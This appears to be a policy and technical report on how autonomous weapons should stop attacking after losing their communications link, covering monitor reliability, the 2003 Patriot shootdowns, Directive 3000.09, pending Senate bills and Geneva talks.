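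*RoboMonitor* (2026) suggests that a monitor can catch about 90% of failures with a false alarm rate of 5%, at least for robots indoors. The system monitored a robot sorting a toolbox in simulation and packing reels in the real world, with 40 trials of each. It caught 11 of 12 failures in simulation and 15 of 18 on the real robot, or 87% overall, and never started a recovery without cause. This is limited evidence that the false alarm rate is below 5%, because at least 50 of the 80 trials had no failure, and a monitor with a 5% rate would get through 50 such trials without a false alarm about 8% of the time. The failures were also easier to detect than a weapon's would be, because a dropped reel is immediately visible, unlike a misidentified tractor.

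Engineers would have to use missions that people have scored to measure how reliably a monitor detects degradation in a weapon. If the monitor caught 90 of 100 degraded test flights, its true detection rate could plausibly be between 82% and 95%. That range would apply only to the kinds of degradation that the engineers had thought to stage.

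## How does a performance-based trigger fail?

A performance-based trigger depends on the weapon's own measurements, and the recogniser produces some of the most important ones. A fault that makes the recogniser mistake a farm tractor for an armoured vehicle can also make it confident in the mistake. Every reading then looks normal, so the trigger does not trip and the attack goes ahead.

### Confident mistakes

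Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a neural network to tell 40 types of civilian vehicle apart in synthetic aperture radar images, which show the ground at night and through cloud. The network correctly named 96.8% of vehicles in new images of the places where it had trained, but only 22.8% in new places. One reason is that it had partly learned the scenery. A network trained on images with the vehicles blanked out still named 75.6% of the missing vehicles in familiar places, but only 6.9% in new ones. A network first trained on about 180,000 radar images did no better in new places, naming 16.8%.

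Another of Shaya's experiments imitated a gap in a weapon's library of known vehicles. The network was trained on images of 30 types from both a shallow and a steep angle, and of ten other types from only the shallow angle. At the steep angle, it recognised 69% of the images of the 30 types but only 9% of those of the ten, and it labelled 89.5% of the images of the ten as one of the 30. When trained without any steep images, it did better on the ten types, recognising 22% of their images. Someone checking only the results for the 30 types would have thought the network fairly competent at that angle. Shaya calls the errors on the ten types confident, but the experiment recorded only which type the network chose, not its confidence.

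Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, did measure confidence. They trained recognisers on two of three types of ship (cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats) and then tested them on all three. A useful warning score should rate the unfamiliar type as more uncertain. The table gives the chance that the score rated an unfamiliar ship as more uncertain than a familiar one, for the best of six models each time. Random guessing would score 50%.

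| Image collection | Unfamiliar type | Score based on confidence | Score based on distance from training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUSARShip | Cargo ship | 63% | 60% |
| FUSARShip | Fishing boat | 42% | 66% |
| FUSARShip | Tanker | 43% | 88% |
| OpenSARShip | Cargo ship | 46% | 58% |
| OpenSARShip | Fishing boat | 75% | 83% |
| OpenSARShip | Tanker | 58% | 48% |

In three of the six cases, even the best model tended to give higher confidence scores to types of ship it had not been trained on than to those it had. Distance from the training images, the idea behind out-of-distribution detection, was usually a better way to identify unfamiliar ships, but it failed on tankers in one collection. It was also often close to chance at catching mistakes between types the recogniser had been trained on. Such a detector might stop the patrol aircraft from attacking an unfamiliar type of vehicle but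 fail to stop it from attacking a misidentified tractor, if the training images included tractors.

Better detectors exist. In a set of aircraft pictures, the method in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) rejected 375 of the 388 unfamiliar items that a plain confidence score had accepted with high confidence. In a set of bird pictures, it rejected 189 of 281. That is a large improvement, but about a third of these unfamiliar birds still got through, even though nobody was trying to fool the software.

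Military software has already performed poorly in a new setting. According to ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the image recognition in Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in drone and satellite pictures, was at first trained only on data from the Middle East. It was of little use when Americans tried to follow refugee movements in Ukraine after the Russian invasion. People noticed because they were using the output, and the developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine. The setting can also change while a weapon stays in one place. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, give the example of an army that changes its uniforms, but they offer no data on how much this would matter.

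### Too few attacks to measure an error rate

If the weapon's confidence is unreliable, a trigger can count its mistakes instead. The statistician Abraham Wald developed an efficient way to do this in the 1940s. His sequential test updates a running score after every result and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough to reach a decision.

Suppose a weapon normally attacks the wrong target in 5% of engagements and a fault raises this to 20%. Engineers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the rise. Each wrong engagement then adds ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.39 to the score, and each correct one subtracts ln(0.95/0.80) = 0.17. The alarm sounds when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. If the score falls to −2.94 first, the test ends with the result that the rate is still 5%.

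At the higher error rate, the score rises by an average of about 0.14 per engagement (0.2 × 1.39 − 0.8 × 0.17). One test in 20 ends at the wrong limit, so the average final score is 0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94 = 2.65. The test therefore takes about 19 engagements on average (2.65 / 0.14), of which about four hit the wrong target. No other test with the same chances of error takes fewer engagements on average, so better software would not shorten the wait.

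The patrol aircraft carries two missiles, so it would need ten patrols to make 19 engagements. A loitering munition destroys itself in its first attack. The score cannot reach the threshold of 2.94 with fewer than three wrong engagements, so the patrol aircraft could fire both missiles at tractors without setting off the alarm. Larger faults take fewer engagements to detect, but even a rise in the error rate from 5% to 50% takes three or four on average, which is more than the aircraft can make in one patrol.

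Without a communications link, the aircraft would also have to assess the results of its own attacks. If its recognition software mistook a tractor for an armoured vehicle, the same software would record the destroyed tractor as a successful strike.

A good overall accuracy score can hide failures on particular types of target. Awais and colleagues trained a model on OpenSARShip and tested it on FUSARShip, where it classified 64% of the ships correctly. It labelled almost everything a cargo ship and recognised no tankers or fishing boats. A weapon with this kind of error could have a tolerable overall record while misidentifying one type of civilian vehicle every time.

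### Shared faults and deliberate deception

Identical weapons run identical software, so Scharre argues that a flaw in one is likely to exist in all of them, and that armed forces should add up the damage the whole fleet could do before anyone corrects the flaw. In one harmless case, the computers on eight American F-22 fighters all shut down when the aircraft crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testing had missed the interaction that caused the shutdown.

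If ten patrol aircraft with the 20% fault each fire two missiles during the same half hour, they will hit about four wrong targets before anybody has scored any of the strikes. The sequential test needs roughly that many errors, but they will all have happened before it can begin. The result could be worse if the fault concerns a particular object, such as a local make of tractor, because every aircraft that meets one will make the same mistake.

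An enemy who understands the recogniser can try to cause either kind of trigger error. The enemy can use deception to hide degradation, so that the weapon misidentifies targets while its measurements stay within their normal range, or to feign it, so that a working weapon registers a fault and breaks off. Feigning degradation has much the same effect as jamming a weapon with a control-loss trigger, and it is safer for civilians than hiding degradation. But if it happens often, commanders will want a looser threshold, which makes real degradation easier to hide.

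Hidden deception is harder to deal with than jamming because the loss of a jammed link is obvious. If someone corrupts the recogniser before the armed forces receive it, the error is part of its normal behaviour, so a monitor that looks for departures from normal won't detect it. ARI concludes that humans must stay involved because they can recognise deceptions that fool an algorithm. This is a reason to keep the communications link, but humans can't catch these deceptions once a weapon has lost it.

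### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The two Patriot shootdowns during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one over Kuwait and one over Iraq, are among the best-documented cases of a highly automated weapon choosing the wrong target. Although crews were supervising the batteries, the official accounts are detailed enough to examine whether a performance alarm would have helped.

The British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when a Patriot battery detected it. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery's crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The computer's criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the aircraft's descent happened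 to match them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq actually had.

The battery then interrogated the aircraft's identification friend or foe system (IFF), a transponder that answers a coded radio signal, and got no reply for two reasons. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, which the cockpit did not show. The battery lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace. The board thought this might also explain the missing codes.

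The British board found that the crew had about a minute to decide. ARI puts it at less than ten seconds, but the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, so its figure deserves more weight. The board also found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that the American investigation found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under the existing rules and had not been negligent.

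An alarm that checked the Patriot's radar and computer would probably not have gone off, because the radar was tracking a real object and the computer applied its criteria as written. A check on the battery's inputs could have tripped, because the battery already lacked Mode 1 codes and a data link when the Tornado appeared. Choosing the fallback action would have been hard, since a battery that held fire whenever its data were incomplete would have been defenceless against a real anti-radiation missile. An alarm in the Tornado would have been more useful. There were procedures for an aircraft with a failed transponder, but the crew could use them only if they knew about the failure. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

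According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, operational testing had already shown that a Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected this underlying weakness or included it in the crews' training.

The US Navy F/A-18 was flying near Karbala on 2 April, returning to its carrier, when a Patriot battery reported it as an Iraqi missile. The regional command centre accepted the track, and seconds later a second battery also reported a missile. There was no missile, but the agreement between the batteries made everyone "increasingly confident", according to the official summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars close to each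 other could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft.

According to the official summary, the command centre ordered two missiles fired, whereas Hawley describes an unintended automatic launch. Either way, the people involved had a link and were watching their screens, but the screens showed wrong information. An Army board later held that the command centre's director had enough evidence to end the engagement after launch, a judgment Hawley regards as hindsight.

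A monitor that compared the two batteries would have made matters worse, because their agreement would have seemed to confirm the false track. A monitor designed to recognise interference between radars might have caught the error, but only if its designers had foreseen the interference.

Counting errors would not have worked either. A task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board (2005) put coalition flights at 41,000, so the Patriots shot down roughly one coalition aircraft for every 20,000 flights. By Hawley's count, however, the Patriots made only 11 engagements, so the two shootings were an error rate of 18%. In the sequential test above, two wrong engagements and nine correct ones give a score of 1.2, and no ordering of them would have raised it to 2.94. The Army did change its procedures after the first shooting, because it knew that a Tornado was missing and what had hit it.

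The task force mostly blamed missing information. Coalition IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Operators had also learned to trust largely automatic software built for heavy missile attacks, but this war had about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile engaged. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that, according to an Army briefing, 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also eroded operators' ability to keep track of aircraft.

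The task force wanted more operator control, but operator control does not always prevent friendly fire. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American fighters over the Red Sea and shot one down. Investigators blamed miscommunication, rushed training and failed equipment, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

### Attacks that become wrong after launch

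The Patriots misidentified their targets, but an attack can also be wrong when the weapon identifies its target correctly. Suppose a ceasefire begins at minute 15 of the patrol, five minutes after the link failed, and at minute 18 the aircraft finds a real enemy tank inside its box. A performance-based trigger would not trip, because the camera is working, the position is accurate and the recogniser is right. A control-loss trigger with a 60-second time-out would have tripped at minute 11, although it cannot detect the ceasefire either.

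Surrender poses a similar problem. The law of war forbids attacking people who have surrendered, but a recogniser that looks for armoured vehicles will classify a tank the same way whether its crew is fighting or has surrendered. It will also do so if friendly troops have captured the tank, or if the enemy has abandoned it, in which case the attack only wastes a missile.

Sensors can reveal some changes. Engineers could add a second recogniser that looks for people and blocks an attack when it finds any close to the target. This would help if a family walked past a targeted tank in the open, but not if they were sheltering in the house next to it. A weapon that homes in on radar signals cannot detect people near the antenna. No sensor on the aircraft can detect that two governments have just signed an agreement.

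The risk grows with the time since the last human decision. If such a change happened in a given area once every 50 hours on average, the chance of one during a 30-minute patrol would be 1%. During the nine hours that a Harpy NG can search, it would be 16%. A better monitor would not reduce this risk, but a working link would if the operators learn of the change in time and can tell which weapons it affects.

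### Stricter thresholds, second sensors and simpler targets

Engineers can make the threshold strict enough that the weapon attacks only when conditions closely match its tests. This reduces errors if the monitor's score indicates when they are likely. In the ship tests where recognisers were more confident about unfamiliar types, requiring a higher minimum confidence would tend to reject familiar ships first, so mistakes would make up a larger share of the remaining attacks.

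A strict trigger can also stop a weapon that is working well. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes an outlier test on radar images of vehicles, set to flag about 1% of images like those in training. On a related set of images, which four trained versions of the recogniser classified very well on average, the test flagged between 45% and 94%, depending partly on the version. An aircraft with such a trigger might hold fire on most patrols, and engineers could not assume that a threshold suited to one version would suit the next.

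A second sensor helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first's. Suppose a camera and a radar each mistake a tractor for an armoured vehicle 5% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong 0.25% of the time. If half of each sensor's errors have a common cause, such as training data from the same few places, both will be wrong about 2.6% of the time, about ten times as often. The two Patriot batteries that wrongly agreed on the F/A-18 show how a common cause can make a cross-check misleading.

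Information that does not come from the recogniser is more valuable. Shaya proposes comparing the angle of each radar image with the library's angles for every vehicle the software might name, and sending the image to an analyst when the gap is large. The aircraft always has the angle, so the recogniser's overconfidence cannot affect this check. Without a link, the image could not reach an analyst, and the aircraft would have to hold fire instead. The rule would catch errors caused by gaps in the library, but not those caused by unfamiliar scenery.

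The most convincing answer is to restrict the weapon to an easier task. Scharre argues that the risks of very simple autonomous weapons may be manageable if people use them only in limited, controlled settings, and gives the undersea environment as an example of a place without civilians. There, a misidentification is less likely to hurt a civilian, and pre-set limits replace much of the monitoring that would otherwise be needed. However, both the target and the surroundings have to be simple. A ballistic missile is a fairly distinctive target, but the Patriots had to pick out missiles in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

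Surroundings also do not stay empty. A fishing boat at 10 knots covers about nine kilometres in 30 minutes, so a commander who wants to be sure that none will enter a patrol box for half an hour needs to know that the water is clear for nine kilometres beyond the box's edge. For a nine-hour search, the distance would be 167 kilometres.

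## What do current rules and proposed laws require when communications are lost?

No published American rule requires an autonomous weapon to stop attacking because it has lost its communications link. The Pentagon had a rule on lost links from 2012 to 2023, but it covered only semi-autonomous weapons. In June 2026 Senator Adam Schiff proposed reviving the rule and extending it to autonomous weapons. A Senate committee based its text mainly on a different bill, and Congress has not yet finished the defence act that would include that text.

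### The lost-link rule of 2012

The Department of Defense issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

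The directive used a control-loss trigger, after which the weapon could attack only preselected targets. It set no time-out and did not define "degraded", but neither omission mattered much, because a semi-autonomous weapon is not supposed to choose its own targets even when the link is working.

The rule did not cover autonomous weapons because the directive made it a condition only for the first of three groups of weapons that could go through ordinary procurement. The other two groups were operator-supervised weapons defending crewed bases and vehicles, and autonomous weapons that used non-lethal means, such as electronic attack, against equipment. Any other autonomous weapon needed the approval of three senior officials before development and again before fielding.

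The lost-link rule therefore prevented a semi-autonomous weapon from becoming autonomous when it lost communications. Applied to the patrol aircraft, the rule would have prohibited what the aircraft was designed to do. The department chose to control such weapons through individual reviews. Reviewers had to check that the design minimised failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system", but their checklist did not require the weapon to stop when its link failed.

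The rule had exceptions even for semi-autonomous weapons. The three officials could also approve one that fell outside the standard conditions, so a manufacturer that wanted a drone to find new targets after losing its link could ask them for approval. The deputy secretary could waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need.

### What the 2023 directive kept

The current Department of Defense text, from January 2023, no longer contains the lost-link rule. Semi-autonomous weapons are still exempt from senior review, but only if they have no mode in which they are designed to operate as autonomous weapons. A drone designed to find and attack targets on its own once jammed has such a mode, so it needs senior approval.

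The change made little difference for that drone, since the 2012 directive would have required much the same review. But it weakened the protection against weapons selecting targets by accident. The 2012 directive required engineers to make sure that a weapon would not begin choosing targets when its link failed. The 2023 directive covers such accidents only through a general duty to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, though it lists communications degradation, jamming and spoofing among the possible causes.

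Under the directive's other stopping rule, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons should complete their attacks within a time, an area and other constraints that match what commanders and operators intended. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". The 2012 version had a similar rule but mentioned only time.

A second change of wording matters more when the link is down. The 2012 directive required the weapon to "seek" operator input, so a weapon that requested input, received none and continued the attack could arguably have complied. The 2023 directive requires the weapon to "obtain" the input, so without a link it must end the attack. However, the 2012 directive called for testing and training to "ensure" this behaviour, while the 2023 directive calls for them to provide "sufficient confidence" in it.

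This trigger applies when the weapon cannot stay within its limits, and losing the link alone does not set it off. The patrol aircraft loses its link at minute 10, but it is still inside its box with 20 minutes of authorised time left, so it may go on attacking. It has to stop at minute 30, or earlier if its position error grows too large to establish whether it is inside the box. Attacking the tractors at minute 18 would be within every limit, so the duty does not protect them.

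Commanders can make the duty stricter, because the directive leaves the "other" constraints to them. If the patrol's commander allowed attacks only with a working link, the duty would become a control-loss trigger. If the commander allowed them only in daylight without snow, it would become a simple performance-based trigger. Commanders are not required to set either constraint, and the aircraft could apply one only if its engineers had given it a way to detect whether the condition was met.

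The directive implies another control-loss trigger. Operators of an operator-supervised weapon must be able to end an attack before it does unacceptable damage, "including in the event of a weapon system failure", and the directive lists jamming as a cause of failure. A weapon that keeps attacking while jammed, with nobody able to stop it, therefore does not seem to qualify as operator-supervised.

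Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against certain attacks do not need the senior review, so the classification is valuable to manufacturers. To qualify, a manufacturer would have to give operators a means of control that jamming cannot disable, such as a cable connection or a switch beside the gun, or make the weapon stop when its connection to the operator fails. This requirement is not explicit in the directive, and a reviewer could interpret the text differently.

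### The Pentagon's AI principles

The Pentagon's principles for AI come closer to a performance-based trigger. In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, recommended that military AI systems allow for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" when they show unintended behaviour. The version that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020 calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The 2023 directive applies this principle to AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

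The later version drops the words "human or automated" from the board's wording on disengagement. Only automated disengagement works under jamming, but neither version requires it, and a remote off switch alone would satisfy either. Neither version gives a measure of unintended behaviour, so a weapon that identifies a tractor as a target with high confidence and attacks it could pass every check its designers had thought of.

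Compliance with the Pentagon's AI guidance is uneven. In 2021 the department followed its AI principles with a memo of six tenets, which include a call for "real-time monitoring." In October 2026 GAO, the congressional audit agency, published a survey of officials from 10 of the more than 300 military projects that use AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the 10 said their project's requirements did not match the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

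Ten projects are too few to say how common this is. Even if GAO had drawn them at random, the "three in ten" figure would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 7 to 65%. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and some were surveillance or planning tools. Two other findings are harder to dismiss. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the tenets are only a memo, not a department instruction. The office that teaches the guidelines had permission in 2023 to hire 10 people, but by February 2026 it had filled three of the posts and was unlikely to fill the rest.

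The directive requires a monitoring regime that identifies changes in a weapon's surroundings, data and use, so that people can retest the weapon or correct its software. This regime also differs from a runtime monitor.

### The overdue update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed Memorandum 11, on AI in national security, which ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and annual reviews after that. As of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 directive is still the best guide to current policy.

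The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the military's AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but its definitions of these terms give conflicting guidance on triggers. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. A weapon that has lost its link is not controllable in this sense, which favours a control-loss trigger. But robustness includes maintaining a level of performance "outside intended operating conditions", and a performance-based trigger would often stop the weapon under those conditions.

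An official who disliked control-loss triggers could cite another clause, which requires that no company or adversary be able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on, unless the government knows and approves. Read literally, the clause rules out a weapon that stops when an enemy jams it. However, it seems to be aimed mainly at suppliers, since it mentions contract terms as the means, and a drafter could answer that the government knowingly approved the trigger.

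Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told a Senate hearing on 19 May, before the memorandum, that the directive "absolutely needs updating" and that policy would have to account for different levels of risk. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that he was answering Senator Joni Ernst, who had asked whether the rules were keeping pace with the department's autonomous warfare group, whose budget was due to rise from $225 million to $55 billion.

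Michael's two examples were craft that search for mines in the Strait of Hormuz and space-based interceptors that might hit a hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. The mine-hunting craft may work underwater, out of radio contact, and the interceptors leave a human hardly any time to intervene. Neither resembles the patrol aircraft over farmland, so a policy with several levels of risk could be stricter with the aircraft. But someone with Michael's examples in mind is unlikely to require every autonomous weapon to stop when it loses its link.

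### Three Senate bills

Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, has the only explicit lost-link rule of the three. Section 3(f) repeats the 2012 wording almost exactly but covers autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms as well as semi-autonomous ones. The 2012 wording barred weapons from attacking individual targets or specific target groups that an operator had not already selected, and the bill adds "general classes or specific types of targets".

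The addition makes the rule harder to interpret. The commander of the patrol aircraft chose a class of target, armoured vehicles, before launch. On a strict reading, the aircraft must not attack any tank it meets once the link is down, because nobody selected that individual tank. But this reading leaves the added words with almost no effect, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that they must mean an operator can select a whole class in advance. The aircraft could then keep attacking armoured vehicles without a link. A Harpy NG, whose operators choose an area and a type of radar, could likewise keep attacking radars of that type.

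The strict reading of section 3(f) is probably right, because on the loose reading it would mostly repeat section 3(c). Section 3(c) already requires a commander's review before a weapon uses force against "previously unauthorized targets", whether or not the communications link is working. Congress could settle the question by deleting the added words.

On the strict reading, "degraded" matters in a way it did not in 2012, because an autonomous weapon must change its behaviour when the link fails. The bill does not define the word or set a time-out. With no time-out, the hypothetical patrol's three accidental outages of 30 seconds each would block attacks for about 90 seconds, or 5% of the patrol. If operators needed 20 seconds after each outage to authorise attacks again, the figure would be about 8%. Most commanders could probably accept that. Under continuous jamming, the aircraft could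 not attack any new targets, but it could still fly, watch and report later. The bill does not require it to return to base or specify whether its authority to attack resumes automatically when the signal returns.

Schiff's exceptions for defensive weapons excuse them from the senior review but not from section 3(f), so an uncrewed ship whose communications were jammed could not shoot at an incoming missile that no operator had selected. Defending an uncrewed ship against missiles is one of the two cases in which Scharre thought autonomous weapons might be desirable. A manufacturer might also argue that the rule does not apply to a weapon that never had a communications link, because it cannot lose communications. If that argument succeeded, designers could avoid the safeguard by building weapons without a link.

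The bill's performance-based duties are vaguer. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within its limits must end it until an operator and a commander have evaluated the problem, and it may not continue after a quick reply. The weapon must also wait for a commander's review before "taking actions likely to result in unintended engagement". To comply, it would have to detect when it is likely to make a mistake, which it cannot do when its recognition system is confident in a wrong identification.

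Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, covers more conditions but provides a weaker response. It calls for "fail-safe mechanisms" that let a human take manual control if an enemy jams, spoofs or attacks the system, or if its performance degrades. These include the conditions behind both control-loss and performance-based triggers. Manual control works well when the operator sits beside the weapon, as on a crewed ship, or flies a drone by fibre-optic cable. It also works if false satellite signals mislead an aircraft whose link is intact, because a pilot can steer by video. But a human cannot take manual control of the patrol aircraft if the enemy has jammed its link, and the bill does not specify what the aircraft should do instead.

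The duty also applies only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". The second qualification is nearly circular, because a manufacturer who designs a weapon without a link can say that manual control is inappropriate given its design. The bill's testing rules are firmer. Before the military fields a weapon that can attack without supervision, the Pentagon's operational test office would have to commission an independent team to attack the weapon under realistic conditions, including jamming, spoofing and disrupted communications. Commanders would then at least know what the weapon does when it loses its link, although the bill does not specify which behaviour should fail the test.

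The third bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, came from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It turns the 2020 principle into a requirement about human operators, who must "retain a means for human intervention to disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended or illegal behaviour. On a literal reading, a weapon that flies on after losing its link breaks this rule, because its operators can no longer intervene. A manufacturer could comply by making the weapon stop when the link fails, but the bill does not require this.

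It also contains an exception made for weapons without a link. The secretary of defense may exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors, on three conditions:

- The department has reviewed the weapon and the secretary has found it safer and more reliable for the task than approved alternatives under continuous human supervision.
- The secretary has told the congressional defence committees how the military intends to use it.
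- None of those committees objects within 30 days.

This test is sensible in principle because it compares results instead of assuming that supervision is always safer. But applying it would require measuring error rates for both weapons in similar conditions, including jamming, and there are few such public data. A weapon that passed would be exempt from the section's other requirements, including the requirement that operators be able to deactivate it.

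Coons and Reed's bill also changes the directive's duty to end an attack, perhaps by accident. The directive requires that a weapon be designed to stay within its limits and that it stop if it cannot. Under the bill, reviewers would check either that a weapon is designed to finish within its limits or, "if not designed as described", that it will stop or get operator input. A weapon designed to stay within its limits would therefore pass even if nothing provided for what happens when it exceeds them.

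The bills would have different effects on the patrol aircraft, which meets the tractors eight minutes after its link fails:

| Text | After the link fails | Attack on the tractors |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, 2023 (in force) | May attack until it cannot keep to its limits | Goes ahead |
| Schiff's bill, strict reading | Must not attack anything new | Blocked |
| Schiff's bill, loose reading | May still attack armoured vehicles | Goes ahead |
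| Kelly's bill | Manual control, if practicable and suited to the design | Goes ahead unless an operator gets through |
| Coons and Reed's bill | Operators should still have a way to stop it, unless the weapon is exempt | Goes ahead unless the designers added an automatic stop |

### The defence act for fiscal 2027

Congress usually makes rules like these through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft's rules largely follow Coons and Reed and take substantial parts from Kelly. The committee's Republican majority accepted them into the base text.

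The draft would require weapons to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or end an attack, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. It would write the directive's review process into law and set up a repository of failures and near misses. It also urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The Arms Control Association's summary describes no lost-link rule like Schiff's, which suggests that the committee left it out, although the summary may have omitted it. The summary also doesn't mention Kelly's qualifying phrases, without which the duty to provide manual control would be much stronger.

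The draft requires the operational test office to check that weapons work against adversaries who adapt. The administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. An understaffed office would struggle to test weapons thoroughly under jamming, and these tests are probably the draft's most useful provision for weapons that may lose their communications link.

The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, and a Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier, 50 to 46, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate needs 60 votes to begin debate. The House bill would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. Both chambers have proposed some form of incident reporting, so it is more likely than the Senate's design rules to be in the final bill.

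Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) explains that in mid-November the two chambers still had to negotiate a compromise and pass it. Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the committee, expected the act and the year's defence spending to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. The spending dispute concerns the size of the defence budget and possible renewed military action against Iran, and has little to do with autonomous weapons. In early December the act still looked unsettled, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about whether Congress would back the new Autonomous Warfare Command.

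If Congress does not pass the act before its term ends in January 2027, the draft and the three separate bills will lapse. Their sponsors are all Democrats and could reintroduce them with better prospects in the next Congress, when their party will control both chambers. The president would still have to sign any bill that passed, or Congress would have to override a veto.

### Negotiations in Geneva

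Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The drafts that government experts worked on between December 2025 and September 2026 cover deactivation and self-neutralisation. In November 2026, governments decided to develop rules.

Operators can deactivate a weapon only if they can reach it over the communications link, whereas a weapon can neutralise itself without them. Self-neutralisation is only a fallback action, though, so a rule that requires it must also specify what triggers it. The 1907 treaty on drifting mines did so by requiring a mine to become harmless within an hour after its user lost control of it.

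The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states limit the targets, duration, area and scale of autonomous attacks, and that humans be able to supervise the weapons, intervene and deactivate them in time. A weapon that kept attacking after jamming cut its link to its operators would not meet the requirement for human supervision, even if it stayed within all the limits. Governments that accepted the recommendation in full would therefore need to require that weapons either keep their link despite jamming or stop attacking when they lose it.

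A time limit on self-neutralisation would be easier to agree on, because inspectors could test the clock on a bench and states would not have to reveal how their links work. For the patrol aircraft, the limit would determine when the missiles become harmless but would not restrict what the aircraft may attack before then.

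## Can the two triggers be combined, and when is each the better choice?

A weapon can carry both triggers, and they rarely conflict until its link fails. Which trigger then leads to less damage depends on how often a weapon that has lost its link is also degraded, how reliably the monitor detects the degradation, and what a degraded weapon would hit.

### Comparing the triggers once the link has failed

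Suppose a weapon has permanently lost its link and then encounters one target. Let q be the chance that the weapon is degraded, H the harm it does if it attacks in that state, and V the value of a sound attack. The monitor detects a fraction d of degraded cases and trips by mistake in a fraction f of healthy ones.

With a control-loss trigger, the weapon never attacks, so it does no harm. But the weapon was healthy with probability 1 − q, and in that case an attack worth V is lost, so the expected loss is (1 − q)V.

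A performance-based trigger can fail in two ways. If the weapon is degraded and the monitor fails to detect the problem, the weapon does harm H, which adds q(1 − d)H to the expected loss. If the weapon is healthy and the monitor trips, the force loses a sound attack, which adds (1 − q)fV.

The table shows three hypothetical cases, all with V = 1 and f = 0.1. Because V is 1, H is the number of sound attacks that one harmful attack would cancel out.

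| Case | q | H | d | Loss, control-loss trigger | Loss, performance-based trigger | H at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 0.02 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 110 |
| City | 0.1 | 100 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 4.09 | 20 |
| Open sea, jamming also blinds the sensors | 0.1 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 1.69 | 10 |

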